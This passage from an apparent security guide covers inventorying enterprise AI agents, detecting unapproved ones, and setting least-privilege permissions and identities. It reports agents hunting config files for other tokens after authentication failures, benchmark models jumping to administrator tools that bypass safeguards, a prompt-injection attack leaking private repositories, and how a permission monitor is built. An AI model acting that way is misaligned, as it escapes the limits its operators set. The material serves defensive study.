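| Owner | A current employee who has accepted responsibility | Copying the builder's name without asking |
| Purpose | The specific job, and the department that relies on it | A label such as "sales assistant" |
| Credentials | An identifier for every key, grant and account the agent can use | Copying the secrets themselves into the inventory |
| Reach | All the operations those credentials allow | Listing only the operations the agent has performed |
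| Triggers | Who or what can start the agent, and how it checks the sender | Recording "automatic" |
| Last run | The date, the expected schedule and the date of creation | Using the credential's last use as the agent's last run |

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents that pass a task to a second agent, which has its own credentials and returns the output. The first agent gains no permissions, but it can obtain data that its own credentials would not let it read. The inventory should therefore list the other agents that each agent can call.

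An inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody builds another agent. A Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Zenity, an agent security vendor, found that many organisations lack a real-time one. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a way to partly automate the updates. A scheduled program reads records from the company's monitoring services and compares the systems in them with the inventory. If a system is missing, the program adds it as "pending review", flags it as needing an owner and a risk level, and assigns an administrator to register it. It also logs each search, even one that finds nothing, so an auditor can check that it took place. The program can find only agents that send records to a monitoring service, which a home-made script probably doesn't do.

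### A test of detectors on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tested how well software can find unapproved agents on Windows computers. For a home-made agent, the list of running programs may show only Python or another general-purpose program that executes the script. A detector could instead look for behaviour, such as holding a connection to an outside service and running commands, but ordinary software does this too. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically but only one communicates with a language model, and a rule based only on behaviour must flag both or neither.

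The researchers ran the test on one laptop in November 2026. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a real model provider and repeatedly sent harmless commands to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The agents used invalid keys, so the providers refused their requests and no language model was involved. The controls were nine ordinary workloads: three behavioural twins, five developers' tasks such as installing packages, and one loop of commands that had inherited an AI-related setting. The table shows the majority result of five runs with a standard user's rights.

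| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 | Agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | All |
| Script-running program with a secure outside connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | One using a local model, one driving a browser, one running under a changed program name |
| Any program with a secure outside connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | One using a local model, one driving a browser |
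| Agent Detector, the researchers' own tool | 12 | 0 | None, but it missed two agents in two runs each |

Searching by name found the commercial tools on the laptop but missed the synthetic agents, because none of them was a known product. Both behavioural rules wrongly flagged all three twins and a package installation. Agent Detector avoided these errors by also checking which service a program was connected to, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services.

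Canale and Soulis write that the comparison favors their tool more than any other result in the paper. They had corrected the tool after it failed on five of the test cases, so its success on those five shows only that the corrections worked. Two of its 12 detections occurred in only three of five runs. The tool also scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting, whereas in normal use it scans once an hour.

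The timing matters because the tool identifies many services from the computer's temporary record of recent address lookups, whose entries expired within five minutes. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open for an hour, unless the agent's provider has a dedicated range of addresses, as Anthropic does. The tool reported an agent that connected only intermittently in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments.

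Agent Detector missed the agents in three further, harder cases: one reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one ran for five seconds, and one ran inside a Linux virtual machine. The behavioural rules caught only the first. A script that runs for five seconds at a random time each day would coincide with an hourly scan about once every two years. A continuous log of started programs and address lookups should do better, though Canale and Soulis did not test one.

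With only 12 synthetic agents, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's detection rate runs from 74% to 100% and overlaps with the intervals for both behavioural rules. The test shows what each method can't detect more clearly than it shows which method is best. All 12 agents were also running, and dormant agents usually aren't. To find a dormant agent on a laptop, a company depends on installed software, configuration files and leftover folders. Agent Detector reads these too, but the test didn't cover that ability.

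### Three sets of figures from interested parties

Companies that sell agent-discovery tools produced or financed the three main sets of figures on forgotten and unknown agents. One of these, Token Security's *Agentic Pulse*, covers agents in the company's customers' systems. It found that 65.4% of the chatbots connected to company systems had never been used, although their access remained active. The figure has no minimum age, so a chatbot built yesterday for use tomorrow counts as never used. It also excludes local and production agents. Still, a chatbot that remains unused months after its creation is among the easiest agents to retire, because no work can depend on it.

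Pogorelec reports that Arrakis Security, a start-up whose product finds and monitors AI agents, examined thousands of agents in customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had last run at least 60 days earlier. The headline of the company's press release, reproduced in Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), leaves out the 60-day threshold and the limit to enabled agents. Pogorelec notes that some agents run only weekly, monthly or quarterly, so part of the 76% may be working as intended.

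Pogorelec also gives a figure of 44% for agents that had not run in 180 days, but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. The natural reading is 44% of all enabled agents. If it meant 44% of the agents already idle for 60 days, then about 33% of all enabled agents had not run in 180 days.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports the results of an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The alliance is a not-for-profit industry association. Token Security commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. In the past year, 82% of respondents said they had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% said they had done so several times. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents.

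At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, which is less contradictory than it looks, because a company that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents and may have good reason for its confidence. The Cloud Security Alliance goes too far in the title of its press release, which states that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, since an agent is no longer unknown once it has been found. The survey is more useful as a guide to where to search. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), which a chatbot platform's list of agents doesn't cover, followed by language-model platforms (47%).

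All three sources have a commercial reason to make the problem look large, and neither vendor's customers are a random sample of companies. A firm may buy a discovery tool because it already suspects that it has lost track of its agents. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the general finding is believable because two vendors with different methods both found that most of the agents they examined were unused.

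The figures also measure exposure, and a company can't convert them into a probability of a breach. In the survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year, but these incidents included operational disruption, and the published results don't separate dormant agents from working ones. To estimate the risk, somebody would have to follow a large group of dormant agents and count how many were misused. In the Klue case, a dormant credential led to a serious breach, but one case can't show how often this happens.

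### Choosing an inactivity threshold

Suppose a company has 1,000 enabled agents and they resemble those of Arrakis's customers. A 60-day threshold gives 760 candidates for retirement and a 180-day threshold gives 440, so the choice affects 320 agents. If the 44% figure is a share of those 760 agents, which is the less likely reading, the longer threshold gives about 334 candidates and the choice affects 426.

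Some of the agents in between are working as intended. An agent that runs once a quarter can be idle for 92 days, so a 60-day rule would flag it for about a third of that time. Which agents are flagged also depends on the review date. If all the quarterly agents last ran on 31 December, a review on 15 February would flag none of them and a review on 15 March would flag them all. Even a 90-day threshold, which Veza used for accounts, would flag them for a day or two in the longer quarters. A 100-day threshold avoids this, but even a 180-day threshold would flag an agent that runs once a year.

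Under the 180-day threshold, an abandoned agent's credentials stay active for about six months before anyone asks about them, compared with two months under the 60-day threshold. A company can reduce both kinds of error by using the two thresholds for different purposes. After 60 days without a run, a reviewer compares the last run with the recorded schedule and contacts the owner if the agent has missed a run or has no schedule. After 180 days, the company presumes that the agent is finished unless the owner gives a reason to keep it. For an agent that has never run, the count starts at its creation.

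The date an agent last ran is sometimes misleading. An agent that responds to outages may properly stay idle for a year, while one that writes a nightly report will look active long after everyone has stopped reading it. The owner has to confirm that the work is still needed, so an agent without an owner needs attention even if it ran recently.

### Which agents to deal with first

The company can't investigate 760 agents at once, so it has to decide which to investigate first. For a dormant agent, the most urgent question is whether an outsider can start it, though reach and autonomy also matter. Many agents start through a webhook, a web address that receives messages from other programs. In a careful design, the sender must sign each message with a shared secret, so that strangers can't start the agent.

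Arrakis found that about a quarter of dormant agents could be started from outside through an unsigned webhook, which would be roughly 190 of the 760. A Japanese summary of the report, *AIエージェントの76％が60日以上未稼働、認証情報は有効なまま 休眠状態の24％は外部Webhookで起動可能* (三村, 2026), gives the share as 24%, or about 182. These agents should come first. Some are less exposed because their webhook addresses contain a long random string that an outsider would have to find, but those addresses may appear in logs, old messages and shared code.

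Within this group, the reviewer can sort agents by the most damaging single operation each could perform. Agents that can create accounts or issue credentials belong at the top, as Microsoft's forgotten test application showed. Agents that can delete or change important records follow, then those that can read confidential data. In Token Security's data, 41% of the chatbots with access to outside tools could both read and write. Arrakis's category of sensitive connections helps little with sorting, because 70% of agents have at least one and the category includes connections to AI services, which many agents need to work.

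Token Security proposes calculating an agent's risk by multiplying its access by its autonomy, the extent to which it acts without a person's approval. It gives no units for either, so the formula is useful mainly for sorting agents into rough groups. The formula also fits working agents better than dormant ones, because human approval limits what an agent does but, as Token Security acknowledges, doesn't protect an exposed credential. Access should therefore count for more than autonomy when an agent is dormant.

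| Dormant agent | Can an outsider start it? | Reach | Needs a person's approval? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers customers' emails with an administrator's key | Yes | Whole customer database | No | 1 |
| Helps IT staff set up accounts | No | Can create accounts | Yes | 2 |
| Adds names from a web form to a mailing list | Yes | One mailing list | No | 3 |
| Summarises a sales table | No | Reads one table | No | 4 |

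The account-creating agent is an exception to the rule of reviewing agents open to outsiders first. Nobody outside can start it, but someone who stole its credential could do far more damage than they could through the mailing-list agent. A company should review the few agents that could do this much damage alongside the 190.

### Testing whether the inventory is complete

A long inventory can still be missing many agents. To check, the company needs a sample of agents it found another way, such as by asking departments what they use or reading invoices from AI providers. It then counts how many of these the inventory already contains. It should add the missing ones only after finishing the count.

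Suppose the inventory lists 1,000 agents and includes 45 of the 50 agents in a sample. Its estimated coverage is 90%, which implies a total of about 1,111 agents, with 111 missing from the inventory. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 78% to 97%, so about 30 to 280 agents could be missing. A company may still find this accurate enough to decide whether to keep searching. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate, based on its own customers, that security teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI systems.

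The calculation works only if the sample is independent of the inventory. Canale and Soulis lacked that independence when they compared Agent Detector's findings on a real workstation with those of a separate script. The two programs agreed on all nine tools they checked, but both read the same kinds of records, so they could have missed the same things. Canale and Soulis therefore treated the agreement as a check on Agent Detector's logic, not as proof that it had found everything.

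Interviews introduce a different bias, because people mention the agents they use and rarely remember the ones they abandoned. A sample drawn only from interviews would mostly show how completely the inventory covers agents in use, which matter least here. Part of the sample should come from old project plans, past invoices and the work of employees who have left. The company can also ask a few engineers to create harmless test agents in different places, without telling the people who maintain the inventory, and check which ones appear in it a month later.

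## Deciding how much an agent may do

Once an inventory shows what each agent can access, someone has to decide how much of that access it should keep. The decision has to account for tasks not yet assigned. Permissions that are too broad give a thief or a mistaken agent more to misuse, but cutting them too far stops legitimate work.

### Why agents get wide permissions

Companies usually grant an agent access before they know what tasks it will do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub through a broad token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. The user could issue a token limited to that job, but the next task may be to fix a failing build,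 which requires writing code, and the one after may concern another repository. A broad token saves the user from issuing a new one each time. It also allows an attack that researchers reported in 2025, in which text planted in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

Scopes are also coarse. A user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob can usually grant only permission to make transfers. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the bank never receives the authorised amount or recipient, so it would accept a transfer of any size to anybody. They doubt that finer scopes such as "transfer up to $500" can solve this, because the number of combinations of amounts and recipients grows quickly. Some amounts also depend on information the agent has yet to look up. An extension to OAuth lets a request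 include these details, but the user then has to approve every call separately.

*Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of permission that apps connecting to Microsoft 365 can request. Delegated permissions let an app act for a signed-in user. Application permissions give it direct access with no user signed in, often across the whole organisation, and typically require an administrator's consent. Resource-specific consent covers a single resource, so the owner of two Teams groups can give an app access to one but not the other. A production agent has no signed-in user, so it often gets application permissions, which Longo and colleagues consider particularly sensitive because the access can be lasting and organisation-wide.

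The person who sets an agent's permissions often benefits from making them broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

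Users who keep the prompts tire of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading, since most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Anthropic got better evidence by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

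The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automated alternative. Low stakes can't explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The finding still weakens any plan that relies on a person to catch an agent's excesses one prompt at a time.

### What breadth buys

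Wrongly refusing an action can also cause problems by leaving a job half done, with a customer's address corrected in one system but not in the next. An employee then has to finish the work by hand, and after a few such refusals will probably ask to widen the agent's permissions.

A low error rate adds up over a long task. When Anthropic ran its automated permission check on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If errors were independent, a task of 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong refusal, and a task of 500 would have an 87% chance. Anthropic therefore returns the reason for a refusal to the agent so that it can try another route, and involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The same error rate would be much harder to accept for a company whose systems end the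 task at the first refusal.

Denying an agent access can also lead it to do something worse. The agent at PocketOS looked for another token when its own credentials failed. In a similar case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Narrowing one credential's permissions therefore helps much less if the agent can read other credentials.

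Broad permissions are least risky where mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic's automated check lets the agent edit files within a project freely, because version control keeps the earlier copies. It examines shell commands and calls to outside services more closely. A company can similarly give an agent broad access to drafts and test data while placing strict limits on payments, deletions and publishing. Confidential data needs strict limits even when the agent can only read it, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

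### When there is no single smallest grant

Least privilege seems to work only if someone can always tell which of two sufficient grants is smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption on the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, which list the operations each scope allows.

In Xu's definitions, a task T is the set of operations an agent must perform. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its reach A(F) is the set of operations that at least one of those scopes allows. The grant is sufficient if its reach contains the whole task (T ⊆ A(F)). It is minimal if it is sufficient and no sufficient grant G has a strictly smaller reach (A(G) ⊊ A(F)).

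One scope is "smaller" than another here only if the other contains it. Suppose a task needs operation a, and the only available scopes are one that allows a and b and one that allows a, c and d. Both are sufficient and neither contains the other, so both are minimal. The first scope's shorter list doesn't make it smaller, because b might delete a database while c and d only read the time.

Such ties are common in Microsoft's table and rarer in Google's. Xu generated tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, and found no single smallest grant for 29.8% to 33.3% of them, depending on the type of permission. The 33.3% figure is based on only 24 tasks. For Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks, which Xu attributes to finer scopes. The tasks came from groupings in the tables, such as all the operations on one kind of resource, and not from deployed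 agents, so a company's agents could meet the problem more or less often.

One of the Google ties concerns reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two scopes are minimal for this task.

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

Google presents the scope in the right-hand column as read-only, but Xu counts 61 operations in it that change something. The count relies mainly on the type of web request each operation uses, so some of the 61 may only read data.

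The better choice depends on the harm the company fears. If the agent will run unattended with access to live tables, the main worry may be that it overwrites or deletes them, which favours the read-only scope. If the agent reads messages from strangers and can send data out, the worry is that hostile text will make it collect information from across the company, which favours the scope that reaches 10 services. But if the agent's account has no access to the other services, a scope that covers them gives it little extra reach, so the read-only scope would be safer on both counts.

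Both scopes allow hundreds of operations for a task that needs very few. Google could remove the dilemma by offering a scope that contains only the operations common to both, but customers can't create one themselves.

Microsoft rates each permission from 1 to 4 by privilege, but competing permissions often have the same rating. In the two types of permission with enough data, the ratings were equal for 67.4% and 74.4% of competing pairs. For listing and creating OAuth grants, one minimal permission reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) and another reaches 11, yet Microsoft rates both at level 4. The equal rating is defensible here because the task itself involves handing out access, which makes even the permission with 11 endpoints dangerous, but an administrator who looked only at the rating would miss the thirtyfold difference in reach.

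Xu also asked six leading language models to choose among sufficient grants for 285 Microsoft tasks. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, another option matched or beat their choice on all four of Xu's risk measures (the numbers of operations, changes and services, and whether the grant allowed administration). A model can therefore score almost perfectly on least privilege and still choose badly. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person approving the grant, who can weigh one harm against another.

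### What agents do with spare permissions

Broad permissions would matter less if agents used only the ones they needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and three have broader authority or bypass a safeguard. The first call to an ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance, but calling the same tool again succeeds.

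In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tried the normal enrolment tool and got a message to retry. It switched instead to an administrator's tool that skipped the enrolment rules, although two other ordinary tools were available.

Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and the rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Failures of ordinary tools had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool too early in 53 scenarios, but it chose one first in only five of them. It had already tried one ordinary tool in 13 and two in 35. The errors were unrelated to permissions, so the benchmark doesn't show how agents react when a system refuses them access. The rates are also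 for specific models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer ones since.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one small model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. Instructing models to prefer the least powerful tool also helped, but less so as failures accumulated.

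In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They compared adding a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", with using the least-privilege instruction from Yang and colleagues. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the largest gain in tasks completed without a high-privilege tool.

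| What the agent received | Used a high-privilege tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used one at any point | Finished the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved early overreach but barely changed how often the agent eventually used a high-privilege tool. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, and then used the high-privilege tool, although a retry would have worked. The instruction may have reduced eventual use more because it told the agent to retry. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not reduce overreach in any model. In a smaller test with two models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their values were random.

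An agent that rarely overreaches can also leave much of its work unfinished. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. With the instruction, it completed 32.0%.

Agents also read more than they need. An agent asked to check a bank balance, for example, might fetch the transaction history as well. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the requests strictly required. The wording of the requests mattered most, as the models called almost exactly the right number of tools for precise requests and about 2.7 times as many for vague ones, although both versions needed the same tools.

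Zhang and colleagues interpreted every request literally, so some of the extra calls may have been welcome. The people they asked to judge 340 of these calls considered 71% unwanted, 12% wanted and the rest neutral.

The most effective remedy was a list in the prompt naming exactly the tools the request required. On average it removed the excess, and agents still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, agents used them roughly in proportion to the number added. An approximate list therefore gives limited protection, and an exact one requires somebody to know beforehand which tools the request needs.

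Having agents review their own planned calls does not require such knowledge. On the less precise requests, this review reduced the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68, but it also reduced the share of needed tools that agents called from 0.94 to 0.89. Asking agents only to justify their calls slightly increased the excess, so the improvement came from making them delete calls.

### Five ways to set the limit

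Labels, instructions and training influence what an agent chooses, but hostile text can undo that influence. A limit that another system enforces still applies even if the agent ignores its instructions. The main methods for setting such limits differ in when somebody sets the limit and how closely it fits the task.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | A list of the agent's jobs | Each job runs with the permissions of all the others | No established figure |
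| Trimming by past use | A log that covers the agent's full schedule | Removes rare permissions that the agent needs and keeps unnecessary ones that it used | No established figure |
| A set computed for each plan (MiniScope) | A plan, and a table of what each scope allows | The plan changes during the work | No established figure |
| Task-scoped authorization (PAuth) | A clear task, and servers that can interpret it | A server misreads the task | None of 100 legitimate tasks refused |
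| Permission at each step | Someone or something to answer every request | People approve without reading, and programs misjudge | People approved 86% of dangerous commands; an automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |

To create a **fixed role**, somebody lists the agent's jobs and includes every operation they require. An agent that drafts replies in the morning and issues refunds in the afternoon can then issue refunds all day. Splitting the work between two agents solves this, but the company has to maintain a second identity.

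A role can also leave out important details. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let a developer choose an agent's tools but don't check each call by default. An agent with a refund tool could then refund any customer, up to whatever amount the tool's credential allows.

**Trimming by past use.** The company gives the agent a wide role, records which permissions it uses and removes the rest. There are usually many to remove. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures mostly describe conventional software, so they are weak evidence of how much access an agent could lose without harm.

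Past use is an imperfect guide to what an agent needs. A 60-day log can miss a permission that the agent uses once a quarter. The log also contains calls that the agent should never have made. If the agent fetched transaction histories whenever somebody asked for a balance, trimming its permissions to match the log would still let it do so. A reviewer should therefore compare a sample of the calls with the requests that led to them before treating the log as a list of needs.

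MiniScope, a framework that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, derives a set of permissions from each plan the agent makes. As Xu describes it, the framework works out which scopes contain others, searches for the set with the best score under a scoring rule, and presents that set to the user for approval. The rule selects one set even when several minimal sets exist, so it may settle a choice between two kinds of harm without the user noticing.

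Users may check an agent's actions more carefully if they approve the whole plan once instead of approving each call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, so the difference doesn't prove that they check its permissions more carefully.

An agent may need a call that its plan left out, for example if it finds two customers with the same name, and it then has to ask for permission again. If the agent reads hostile text before planning, that text can also influence the permissions it requests. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) avoids this by setting a ceiling for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. When the agent passes work to sub-agents, their permissions stay within the same ceiling.

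**Task-scoped authorization.** PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, checks the details of each call against the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account:

1. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the request into the call it should expect, which is a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance that Citi reports.
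2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure unnoticed.
3. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and passes on the signed balance. Chase checks the signature and the calculation, and makes the payment.
4. If the agent asks for $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls they had altered, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth allowed all the tasks and blocked all the altered calls. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of wrong refusals on similar work could still be almost 4%.

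The test also assumed every request was unambiguous, but Zhang and colleagues found the most excess with vague requests. Sharma and colleagues suggest the agent could restate an unclear task and ask the user to confirm it. This would bring back some of the approvals that PAuth removes. Each server must also run a language model and read the user's request, so a company can't adopt PAuth for an outside service unless the provider does too.

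Enforcing a limit is easier than working out from a request what the limit should be. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote out the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service checked every call against that list. A company could do the same for a few repetitive jobs without relying on a model to interpret the request. Writing out limits this way would be impractical for an assistant that gets a different request every few minutes.

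One option is to start the agent with very few permissions and have it ask for more as it needs them. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's interfaces and found that taking the narrowest grant at each step produced the smallest possible total in 98.8% to 99.5% of them, so the small grants rarely added up to more access than necessary. Google's scopes are unusually fine-grained, so the result may not hold for Microsoft's. The harder problem is answering all the requests, because people quickly stop reading them.

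In Anthropic's auto mode, a second language model decides whether to allow the agent's actions, in place of the user. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that human testers had seen. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%. Because that sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

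Elastic least privilege adds a budget and a time limit to permission requests. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Borrowing uses up the budget, which refills slowly. A borrowed permission lapses when its time limit expires, the agent returns it or the budget runs out.

The base price per minute is 1 unit for borrowed read access, 3 for write access and 9 for admin access. The system multiplies this by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present, so the price rises as the agent gets closer to completing the combination. The usual forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three present and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third.

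In the paper's example, an agent that already reads public issues, and so receives untrusted input, must fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write adds a second element of the combination, which raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that holds both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. One that reads first, adds write access only when it has a fix, and gives it up after six minutes uses 93 units, including a small amount added for repeated requests.

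These numbers come from an illustrative simulation of a proposal, so they show how the pricing works, not how agents would respond to it. The October experiment with tool labels tested only whether agents respond to visible costs, and it had no budget to enforce them. In a simulated attack on the elastic system, the agent could not publish private code, but it gained access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out.

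A company can combine these methods. A fixed role suits a production agent whose job is steady, and the company can trim that role after one full cycle of work. A local agent's tasks change too often for a fixed role, so it is more practical to run an automated check at each step and have a person approve the few irreversible actions. A shared chatbot should have only the permissions that are appropriate for the least trusted person who can open it.

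### Testing whether the limits fit

A company can use two measures to check the limits it has set on an agent. The unused share is the proportion of permitted operations that the agent did not perform over a period covering its full schedule. The wrong-refusal rate is the proportion of legitimate tasks that the limits prevented it from finishing. Either measure is easy to improve alone, by removing all permissions in the first case or granting them all in the second.

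Suppose an agent may perform 400 operations and has used 40, leaving 90% unused. The narrowest available grant that covers its work allows 100. Switching to that grant removes 300 operations and lowers the unused share to 60%. The company can't remove the remaining 60 unused operations until the provider offers a finer scope. For the same reason, an agent that called a single BigQuery operation would leave more than 99% of either minimal scope unused. A sensible target is therefore the unused share under the narrowest grant that covers the agent's work, rather than zero.

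Counting unused permissions gives them all equal weight, but an unused permission to create accounts can matter more than hundreds of unused permissions to read. The reviewer should list every unused permission to delete data, move money, publish something or grant access, and either remove it or record why the agent must keep it.

The reviewer should count refusals by task, because a single wrong refusal among 100 calls can stop the whole job. The refusal log won't show every failure, since an agent may give up without attempting a call that the limits would block, and some employees finish the work themselves without reporting a problem. The reviewer should therefore also examine a sample of tasks the agent didn't finish. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks have a wrong refusal, the reviewer needs about 300 representative tasks without one.

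If the unused share is well above the target and refusals are rare, the permissions are too wide. If the share is near the target and refusals are frequent, they are too narrow. If both numbers are high, the agent probably has the wrong permissions for its current work, which can happen when its job changes but its role isn't updated. The company should set an acceptable refusal rate before it starts narrowing permissions, or people will use each complaint to argue for restoring the old role.

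Both numbers describe a single agent. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) warns that permissions that look harmless separately can be harmful when combined across agents. An agent that can't read the payroll may still be able to approve another agent's request to read it. For agents that exchange work, the reviewer should repeat the check on their combined permissions.

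## Choosing the agent's identity and type of credential

Permissions belong to an identity, so a company must decide which identity an agent will use as well as what the agent may do. The agent can use its user's identity, share a service account with other programs, have its own identity, or carry a token that names both the user and the agent. The company must also choose a type of credential, which determines how long a stolen copy works and whether a forgotten agent can keep renewing its access.

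### Four arrangements

Suppose the ten members of a support team use an agent to look up orders and issue refunds. Most of them are allowed to refund up to $50, while the team leader can refund any amount.

If the agent uses the identity of the employee making the request, the order system applies that employee's limit, so a junior employee can't use the agent to issue a $500 refund that exceeds her limit. But the agent can also open everything else she can open, and the log shows her name whether she or the agent issued the refund. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, calls this arrangement impersonation.

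If the agent shares a service account with a reporting script and a billing program, it has the permissions of all three. The order system can identify only the account, so it can't apply each employee's limits, and the log can't show which program acted.

An agent with its own identity can be permitted only to look up orders and issue refunds, and the log records its actions under that identity. But the order system still can't identify the employee making the request. If the agent is allowed to refund $500, a junior employee with a lower limit may be able to get a $500 refund issued by asking the agent. This resembles the original confused deputy, a compiler at Tymshare that could write to files its users could not. A developer can program the agent to check each employee's limit, but the order system then depends on the agent to do so correctly.

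A delegated token identifies the employee and the agent in separate fields. The order system can check that both are allowed to issue a refund before approving it, and it can log both names, but someone has to program it to do so. If it reads only the employee's field, the result is the same as if the agent had borrowed the employee's identity.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | What the log shows | When the user leaves | Where a confused deputy can arise |
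|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity | The user's, in full | The user | Access ends if the credential depends on the user's account | Hostile text can direct the agent to anything the user can reach |
| Shared service account | Those of every program on the account | The account | Nothing changes | Anyone who can instruct the agent may use permissions meant for other programs |
| Own identity | The agent's | The agent, but not who asked | Nothing changes, but the agent is orphaned if the user was its owner | A user can have the agent do things the user may not do |
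| Delegated token | Those that the user and agent share, if the service checks both | The user and the agent, if the service logs both | Access ends once the authorization server stops honouring the user's grant | Hostile text can misuse whatever the token allows |

Some agents don't fit the table. An agent in a group chat may take instructions from several people with different permissions, and South notes that no popular protocol supports this. He advises matching the agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. Another difficult case is an agent that operates a browser where the user has already logged in. Its requests arrive as part of an ordinary session, so the website can't distinguish the agent from the user.

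### Borrowed or separate identity

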